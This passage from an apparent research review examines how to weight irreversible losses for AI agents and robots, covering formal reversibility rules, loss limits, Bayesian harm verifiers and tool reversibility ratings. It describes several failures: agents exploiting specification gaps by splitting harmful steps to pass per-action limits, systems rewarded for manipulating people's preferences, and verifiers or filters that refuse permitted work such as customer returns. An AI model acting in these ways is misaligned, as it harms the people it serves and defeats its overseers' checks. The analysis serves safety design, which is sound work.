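This seems to conflict with *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), which proves that an agent with nearly correct values can produce the worst possible outcome. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combinations of settings. People value three of the combinations at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it causes the crash.

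The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error. The railway agent is wrong about only one state in four, but its error there is as large as the scale allows. The bound on weights adds up the sizes of the errors, so a single large error makes the bound large. Having 99% of the weights accurate therefore does not guarantee safety. If a learner gets 99 weights almost right but gives 0 to an option that should have 0.5, its bound is at least 0.5.

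Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about but makes different trade-offs. In their example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some trade-offs, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. They show that such agents are possible but don't show that training is likely to produce them. They expect the most natural near-copies of human values to be well aligned if the test for similarity is strict.

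The error is also hard to measure, because nobody has the correct weights to compare with. Designers can test a learned reward on examples, but *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can mislead. A low enough average error guarantees that the agent will do nearly as well as it could have. But for any fixed average error, there are realistic sets of test data for which the agent can still do very badly, mainly because optimisation takes it into situations that were rare in the data. If a hospital's feedback contained thousands of judgements about cups and floors but only one about allergy notes, a wrong weight on the notes would barely change the average error.

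### Options with a weight of zero

The bound does little to protect small options that the weights leave out. Suppose an allergy note should have a weight of 0.02 but has 0, with the difference spread over the other options. No score is then wrong by more than 0.02. But destroying the note carries no penalty, so the robot will destroy it to save a hundredth of a point, even if β is 1,000 and the penalty should have been 20.

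*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that the harm from leaving things out of an objective can be systematic rather than accidental. In its model, the things people value compete for limited resources. If an agent's objective omits some of these things and the agent settles on a final state, it will have driven each omitted thing to its minimum, because otherwise it could have taken a little more from that thing to improve something in its objective.

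Their example is a system that recommends content and affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The designer values the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and none can fall below 0. A system told to maximise only revenue and engagement raises both to 7.07 and lets the other two fall to 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's total falls from 20 to 14.1. Under fairly general conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough below 0.

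Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the problem disappears if the agent leaves the attributes omitted from its objective unchanged, since any gain in the objective is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard to achieve when those attributes are many and unknown. A neutral count is an attempt to achieve it, which suggests keeping the count as a base for the learned weights instead of replacing it with them.

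### A floor of equal weights

In the 20-state hospital model, a designer could take 90% of each score from the learned weights and 10% from the equal count. Breaking the egg would then score 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, and deleting the record would score 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. Deleting the record would still correctly score much higher than breaking the egg.

Adding a nurse's locket to the model shows what the floor protects. The locket is either intact or destroyed, and the learned weights leave it out. The model now has 40 states, and the scores for the egg and the record don't change. The last column of the table gives the values of β that stop the robot from deleting the record for 20 points but let it cook a breakfast worth 30 points.

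| Share of equal weights | Break the egg | Delete the record | Destroy the locket | Suitable β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 20.2 to 3,000 |
| 10% | 0.099 | 0.941 | 0.05 | 21.3 to 303 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.745 | 0.25 | 26.8 to 66 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

Without a floor, the robot will melt down the locket for any gain. With a 10% floor and β at 300, it won't do so for less than 15 points. A larger floor protects the locket only slightly better, because it also raises the penalty for breaking eggs, and the designer then has to lower β so that the robot can still make breakfast. Even with a 50% floor, the robot will melt down the locket for a gain of more than about 16 points.

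The floor makes the robot less useful in small ways. With β at 100, an egg sandwich worth 5 points is no longer worth making, because the penalty for breaking the egg is 9.9 points instead of 1. The range of suitable values for β is also about a tenth as wide, so the designer has to choose β more carefully.

The floor also has the same faults as the equal count. Once the egg is broken, destroying the locket scores only 0.005, because few states are left to lose. The floor doesn't protect the locket at all if the model leaves it out. And if the designer spreads the 10% over a list of 1,000 goals instead of over states, each goal gets only 0.0001, so even with a β of 300 the penalty is only 0.03 points per goal. The floor is still worth having when a designer expects gaps in the learned weights, because it needs no extra information about values and its errors have a different source. It therefore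 partly answers Turner's objection about shared failures.

### Whose weights to use

So far there has been one correct set of weights, but people disagree about what matters. Suppose three colleagues rank the loss of a medical archive, a chapel and an old oak tree, from worst to least bad:

- Ana: archive, chapel, tree
- Ben: chapel, tree, archive
- Caro: tree, archive, chapel

Two of the three think losing the archive is worse than losing the chapel, two think losing the chapel is worse than losing the tree, and two think losing the tree is worse than losing the archive, so majority voting produces no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) discusses the general result that, with three or more alternatives, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few conditions that seem reasonable. The method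 must rank one alternative above another whenever everyone does, compare any two alternatives only by how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person's ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply to weights, because they express how much worse one loss is than another, not just the order. A designer can average them and always get a ranking. But averaging assumes that a weight of 0.3 means the same thing to everyone, and it can make strong attachments that few people share count for almost nothing. If the widow gives her husband's bath water a weight of 0.6 and 999 other people give it 0, the average is 0.0006. With β at 300, the robot will knock over the bucket to gain 0.2 points.

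The designer could instead use the highest weight that anyone gives each option. That protects the water, but it also lets one person deeply attached to eggs stop the hospital from serving breakfast. Armstrong's proposal to use only the values people share would leave the water unprotected, because hardly anyone shares the widow's. A more promising rule would give people more say over their own things, so that the widow decides about the bucket and each patient about their own record. The robot would then need to know who owns what, which hospitals often write down. The rule wouldn't settle disputes over things that belong to everyone, such as the oak tree.

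### Values that change after the loss

People also change their minds. A year after losing the water, the widow may have accepted the loss and give it a weight of only 0.05. With β at 100, the penalty for kicking the bucket is 60 points by her earlier weight and 5 by her later one. If the robot would gain 20 points by kicking it, its choice depends on which weight it uses.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change over time. It models preferences as reward functions that can change while the system runs, partly because of what the system does. It finds that common training methods resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing people's preferences or for keeping them from changing. A robot that used the widow's later weight would have a similar incentive, because it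 could cut its penalty by 55 points by persuading her that the water never mattered.

Using the weights people had just before the action removes that incentive, but it doesn't protect things they come to value later. Suppose a patient gives a box of old letters a weight of 0.01, and there is a 10% chance that in 30 years they will give it 0.3. The expected later weight is 0.039, nearly four times the present one. A robot that throws the letters away now is following the patient's wishes but may still cause a loss they will regret. A floor of equal weights gives some protection because it covers things that nobody values yet.

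Marklund and colleagues recommend updating an AI system's objective as it learns more about what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can keep improving outcomes if each new objective covers whatever matters most at that moment, the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and it does not destroy resources for nothing. If the system can waste resources, it can do any amount of damage before the next update, so the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

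Updates are least useful for permanent losses. If the robot has protected the letters too strictly, the patient can lower their weight and have them thrown away, but raising the weight can't bring back letters the robot has already thrown away. This is a reason to lower weights more slowly than to raise them, though a hospital that did this for long enough would run out of storage space.

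## Putting the choice into rules that software can check

A hospital that has chosen a measure of loss still has to turn it into a rule. In the designs that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a verifier checks a system against a safety specification, which has to be in a formal language. One such language is computation tree logic, which Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed in 1981. It treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. In this logic, a reversibility rule is very short:

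AG EF g

A means "on all paths", G means "at every point", E means "there is a path" and F means "at some point". The formula AG EF g means that from every state that can arise, there is still a way to reach g.

A program known as a model checker can test this in three steps:

1. Start with the states in which g holds and work backwards, adding every state from which one action can lead into the set, until there is nothing left to add.
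2. Work forwards from the starting state to list every state that can arise.
3. Check that the backward set contains every state on the forward list.

Suppose g is "record stored" in the 20-state hospital model. The record is stored in ten states, and no action restores a deleted record, so the backward set contains only those ten. The rule fails if the robot is allowed to delete the record, because all 20 states can then arise, but it holds if deletion is forbidden, because only those ten can.

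A verifier can't tell from a log of what happened whether such a rule holds, because the rule depends on what could have happened instead. Two hospitals might have identical logs for a year in which nobody needs a deleted file, even though only one has a backup. The verifier therefore also needs a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues add that reward functions usually can't express properties of this kind.

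### Every state or a protected set

The most neutral version applies the formula to every state the robot's permitted actions can bring about, so the robot must be able to get from any of these states to any other. In the hospital model, that leaves only the nine states in which the egg is whole and the record is stored, and the only permitted action is moving the egg. The robot can't make an omelette, because it can't make a broken egg whole again. It also can't give a patient a dose of medicine or use up a sheet of paper.

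The rule becomes stricter still if the model includes a clock, because no state ever recurs and even waiting breaks the rule. Logs cause the same problem. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon for running AI agents. The system records each agent's turns in a log that the agent can't write to. It only ever adds entries, and even rewinding an agent to an earlier point adds one. If the state included the log, nothing the agent did would be reversible, so a designer has to leave the log out.

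A protected set avoids this by applying the formula only to chosen options. If "record stored" is the only member, the robot may break any number of eggs, but it may delete the record only if a backup exists, because the record can then be restored. A protected set is an extreme kind of weighted count, in which no reward can justify losing a member and all other losses have zero weight.

Somebody has to choose the members of the set. *QCTL model-checking with QBF solvers* (2020) describes a formula, the reset property, with which software can look for a set by itself. It holds if there are at most m states such that the system can always get back to at least one of them. In the original hospital model, the single state with the egg broken and the record deleted is enough, because the robot can reach it from anywhere. *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (2015) studies a similar property, that a program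 can always still reach a state in which it stops, and proves that one way of leaving out states to save work doesn't change the answer. Checking this property helps engineers find programs that could run forever, but a robot that has wrecked everything it can has also reached a stopping point. Software can check both properties without any information about values, but neither protects anything in particular.

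Protected options can also conflict. Suppose the hospital has one dose of a medicine that expires tonight, and the protected set contains "patient A treated" and "patient B treated". Treating either patient makes it impossible to treat the other, and waiting until tomorrow makes both impossible. No plan satisfies the rule, and a protected set doesn't rank its options, so it can't help the robot choose.

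Another weakness of the formula is that it requires only that some path to g exists, however unlikely or slow. If glue holds a broken vase together half the time, or even once in a million attempts, "vase whole" is still reachable after the break. The path might also depend on a technician who has no reason to help. Dalrymple and colleagues mention probabilistic versions of the logic, which can require the chance of reaching g to stay above a limit. A limit of 0.9 would rule out relying on glue that works half the time. A designer can also set a deadline, so that a record that takes a year to restore counts as lost.

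### Setting a limit on loss

A designer can set a limit on a loss score instead of protecting an option absolutely or ignoring it. The rule is then AG (loss ≤ limit), and the verifier rejects any plan that could exceed the limit. The table applies one neutral and one weighted limit to the scores from the hospital example.

| Rule | Break the egg | Delete the record |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral loss of at most 0.7 | 0.9, forbidden | 0.5, permitted |
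| Weighted loss of at most 0.05 | 0.01, permitted | 0.99, forbidden |

The neutral rule gets both cases wrong, and no change to the limit can fix both, because any limit high enough to permit breaking the egg also permits deleting the record. With the weighted scores, any limit from 0.01 up to just below 0.99 gives the right answer in both cases, so the designer doesn't have to choose the limit carefully.

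The designer must also decide whether the limit applies to each action or to the total. Suppose the neutral limit of 0.7 applies to each action. The rule then forbids breaking the egg while the record is stored, but permits deleting the record. Deleting it leaves ten states reachable. Breaking the egg then removes nine of them, which scores 9/20, or 0.45, so the rule permits that too. A robot that needs to make an omelette can therefore delete the patient's record first and then break the egg. A limit on the total prevents this, because the two actions together score 0.95.

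Ordinary work can use up a limit on the total. Suppose the kitchen has ten eggs with a weight of 0.01 each, and the record has 30 pages with a weight of 0.03 each. With a weighted limit of 0.05, the robot can never break more than five eggs. The designer could reset the total every morning, but the robot could then delete one page a day and destroy the whole record in a month without breaking the rule. It is better to include the daily egg delivery in the model. A used egg is then no longer a permanent loss, while a deleted page still is, and the total never needs resetting.

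### A correct proof of a harmful plan

Suppose the egg is an heirloom, painted by a patient's late mother, and nobody told the person who set the weights. The robot's plan to break it for breakfast scores 0.01, below the limit of 0.05, so the verifier certifies it. The proof correctly shows that the plan meets the specification, but the specification is wrong, so a faster computer or a stricter proof checker would certify the same plan.

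The neutral limit of 0.7 would have saved the heirloom, but only because it forbids breaking any egg. If the designer required plans to meet both limits, the robot could neither break the egg nor delete the record, so it would go back to moving the egg around.

Searching for good plans can make such mistakes more likely to matter. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises against the stand-in, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A robot that searches thousands of plans for the most efficient one below the limit will tend to find plans that destroy things the weights leave out. A limit creates less pressure to exploit errors in the weights than a penalty does, because the robot gains nothing by lowering the score further once a plan is below the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications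 to have this property, so they require that a system be able to satisfy them completely.

They also sort specifications into eight levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows what each level might look like in the hospital.

| Level | Kind of specification | Hospital version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot runs unchecked |
| 1 | Human judges rate safety by intuition | Staff watch trial runs |
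| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets | "Don't destroy anything important" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | AG EF "record stored" |
| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | A limit on damage to anything that a network classifies as treasured |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Thousands of weights that AI drafts and staff check |
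| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm to patients and staff |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The correct weight for every possible loss |

A rule that protects every state takes about as much work to write as a level 3 rule, and it was appealing because it seemed to offer the coverage of level 6 for that amount of work. With a protected set or a short list of weights, the designer gives up that coverage so that the robot can do its job. Learned weights belong at level 4, where the heirloom is safe only if the network recognises it. The levels assume that a rule succeeds, so a level 4 rule with a poor network may protect less than a good level 3 rule.

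The level of specification needed depends on the task. For an AI system that translates a program into another programming language, Dalrymple and colleagues specify that the new program must do the same thing as the old one and lack certain kinds of security flaw, so nobody has to weigh one loss against another. For a household robot, they outline a specification that "no harm comes to humans", which does not settle how to measure harm.

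### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

A verifier can be designed so that the definition of harm is a separate part. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) represent harm as a variable H, which is 1 if an action violates the safety specification and 0 if it doesn't. Their verifier calculates an upper bound on the probability that H is 1, and rejects the action if the bound is above a threshold. The mathematics works for any definition with two outcomes, so H could mean "neutral loss above 0.7" or "weighted loss above 0.05". The verifier would work equally well with either definition, but the choice would change what it protects.

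The method helps somewhat when the definition is uncertain. The verifier assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works and what counts as harm, based on the evidence so far. It then uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every likelier theory. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the egg is ordinary and a 10% chance that it is an heirloom, and that breaking it is harmful only if it is an heirloom. Averaged over both theories, the probability of harm is 10%. With α at 0.05, the heirloom theory is plausible, so the verifier uses a probability of 100% and forbids breaking the egg. With α at 0.2, it ignores the heirloom theory and allows it.

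A small α therefore protects heirlooms, but it can also stop the robot from using any egg that might be one. Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in a simulation of a ten-lever gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high. Over 10,000 rounds, a verifier with a very small α rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely blew up the machine but earned very little. They list how to limit such excessive caution as their first open problem.

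The guarantee also requires the correct theory to start with a probability above zero. If no theory includes the possibility that somebody treasures an egg, no value of α protects the egg. In the simulation, harm was a payout above a set number, so defining it wasn't difficult. Bengio and colleagues assume that somebody has already specified harm, perhaps in ordinary language. They say that how to turn such a description into a variable like H is another open problem.

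### Rating the tools of software agents

Developers of software agents face the same choice when they decide which actions an agent may take without asking. The simplest approach is to sort the actions by whether anyone can undo them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

- actions that change nothing, such as reading a file;
- reversible actions, such as creating a file that the agent can delete again;
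- compensable actions, such as booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data.

Zhai and colleagues then calculate a "reversibility ratio", the share of available tools that change nothing or that the agent can exactly undo. The ratio is value-neutral because it counts every tool equally, however much damage the tool could do. An agent with nine tools for reading files and one for paying the entire payroll has a ratio of 0.9. If a developer splits the file-reading tools into 99, the ratio rises to 0.99, though the agent can do just as much damage. They use the ratio to estimate how hard it will be for an agent to adapt when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Even for that purpose, it works well only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

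Whether an action is compensable already depends on what people want. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if a further action can leave the world in a state acceptable under the user's new instructions. Another seat on the same train may be acceptable to one passenger but not to a parent who needs to sit beside a child.

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a finer division of actions into classes, with a suggested policy for each. The last column shows how many of the 536 tools in their draft registry fall into each class.

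| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Act freely | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
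| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

The classes leave out severity, so emailing a canteen menu to a caterer and emailing a patient's record to a stranger are both R4. An operator therefore can't tell from the class alone which of two R4 requests deserves more attention.

Even without severity, the ratings are hard to agree on. The reviewed rating matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools, but this doesn't measure agreement between independent people, because the reviewing author approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. The disagreements still show a pattern, since the reviewer raised the rating for 67 tools and lowered it for only six. Of the 31 tools that the draft had placed in R1, the reviewer left one there and moved 15 to R2, rejecting most of the draft's claims of exact restoration.

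Tool makers' own labels aren't enough to classify tools either. Many tools carry standard labels that indicate whether they only read data, whether they can destroy it and whether they affect the outside world. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into classes, the results differed from their draft classification for 118 of 481 tools. The conversion never produced R2, because the labels don't indicate which substitutes people would accept.

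"Exact" restoration also depends on what counts as part of the state. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether they could undo changes in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files. They compared the files, the changes waiting for the next saved version, the latest saved version and the markers that show an unfinished merge of two versions. They said in advance that they would ignore Git's record of past positions, leftover stored data and some timestamps. Under this definition, the documented undo command exactly reversed an ordinary save. It failed when a merge was unfinished, because it didn't restore the merge markers. If they had also chosen to ignore those markers, that undo would have counted as exact.

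A related test shows why a rule of the form AG EF "starting state" can be harmful. An agent created a database table, somebody else added a row, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database matched its starting state exactly, but the other person's row was gone. A protected set would need to include work that people add later, which nobody can list at the start.

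### Adding importance to a rating

A scale can include more than reversibility without asking what each particular file or message is worth. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades harmful actions from L0 to L6:

- L0 and L1 cover cases with no harmful effect, including attempts that a safeguard blocked.
- L2 is a reversible effect on the user alone.
- L3 is an irreversible effect on the user alone.
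- L4 is an effect on somebody else or on something shared.
- L5 is an expansion of privilege, such as giving another person lasting access to a file.
- L6 is a series of harmful actions that become more severe.

A program can assign most of these levels from a small table of each tool's effects. It checks first for expanded privilege, then for effects on other people, then for irreversibility. A harmful calendar invitation to an outsider therefore ranks above the permanent deletion of a user's only copy of a thesis, even if the user can cancel the invitation. This order may suit a company that worries most about leaks and access. It is a judgement about which kinds of harm matter more, and it does not depend on what the agent deleted or shared.

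Numerical weights allow finer distinctions. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a human curator describe how an agent could undo each tool's effects. An exact undo scores w, the curator's confidence in the description. An undo that works only under certain conditions also scores w if they hold, and otherwise 0. If the agent can only compensate for an action, the score is

w × (1 − loss weight)

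where the curator chooses the loss weight for each kind of remaining loss, such as a cancellation fee. Actions that permanently use something up or have outside effects score 0. A sequence of actions receives the score of its weakest step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. With w at 0.9, a loss weight of 0.05 gives 0.855, which passes, and a loss weight of 0.15 gives 0.765, which doesn't. Because only the weakest step counts, ten small losses score the same as one.

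Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service tasks with six AI models in three industries. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. In retail, it often blocked customers' returns and exchanges because the curator had marked them as having outside effects, and the task score of one large model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A customer who asks to return a coat wants the agent to do something it can't undo. Kang and colleagues therefore describe their own score as a measure of recoverability, not of whether an action is safe or whether the user authorised it.

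The loss weights seem to have made little difference. Across 58 settings of the weights for one model, the effect on its score never changed by more than 0.053. In a separate test on airline tasks, a stripped-down version that refused nearly every change improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The experiment gives no evidence that detailed information about recovery worked better than refusing almost everything. It also measured how many tasks were completed rather than how much harm was prevented, so it can't show whether the weights ranked losses correctly.

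### Certificates for running agents

A developer can define a set of unsafe states and limit the chance that an agent ever enters it, instead of scoring each action. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes each state by a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether a person has confirmed the change. An engineer chooses the facts and marks which combinations are unsafe. A filter then decides which actions to permit in each state.

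The certificate comes from working backwards through the task. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has stopped safely. In any other state, it is the expected risk after the worst action that the filter permits. Suppose each step carries a 0.5% chance of accidentally deleting a patient's record. Over ten steps, the total risk is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%, which is within a 5% limit. An eleventh step would raise the risk to 5.4%, so the filter would have to forbid at least one action.

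Real probabilities are uncertain, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and assume the worst values consistent with those logs. In a simulated grid where they could calculate the true risk, the certificate's upper bound was 7.2% and the true worst case was 0.9%. The certificate still holds if a developer replaces the AI model behind the filter, as long as the environment, the list of facts and the notion of harm stay the same.

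Their file-system example shows how much the unsafe set depends on people's wishes. An agent that edits a company's live files after confirmation is doing its job, but it causes harm if it makes the same edit without confirmation, even if the resulting files are identical. The engineer has protected authorisation, which neither a neutral count of file states nor a test of reversibility would capture.

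Baheri and Wei can partly test whether the engineer has chosen the right facts. If the list is complete enough for the calculation, earlier events shouldn't help predict what happens next once the current facts and the action are known. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the shortened list failed this test in four of the seven situations with enough data. Baheri and Wei acknowledge that passing doesn't prove a list is adequate. The test also checks only whether the list is good enough for prediction, not whether it includes what matters to people. A computer deletes a treasured photograph the same way as any other file, so the test couldn't detect from the logs that "somebody treasures this" was missing from the list.

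Eisenach and colleagues use a more neutral rule with milder consequences. Their system lets an agent act without review when the system can undo the action or when a permission has limited the action's reach in advance. Under the default settings, any tool that meets neither condition goes to review. A separate AI model first looks for a safer way to do the same work, and if it doesn't find one, a person decides. The developers wrote the system in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved that tools that meet neither condition can't skip review. They also proved that the system can restore an edited file to exactly its earlier contents, assuming that Git's storage returns what it saved.

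These proofs need no information about what a file is worth. As a result, some reviews are unnecessary, but these are easier to tolerate than a ban on every irreversible action. But the permissions still involve judgement. An agent may send a request to an approved website without review, even though nobody can take the request back, because somebody decided beforehand that requests to that site were acceptable.
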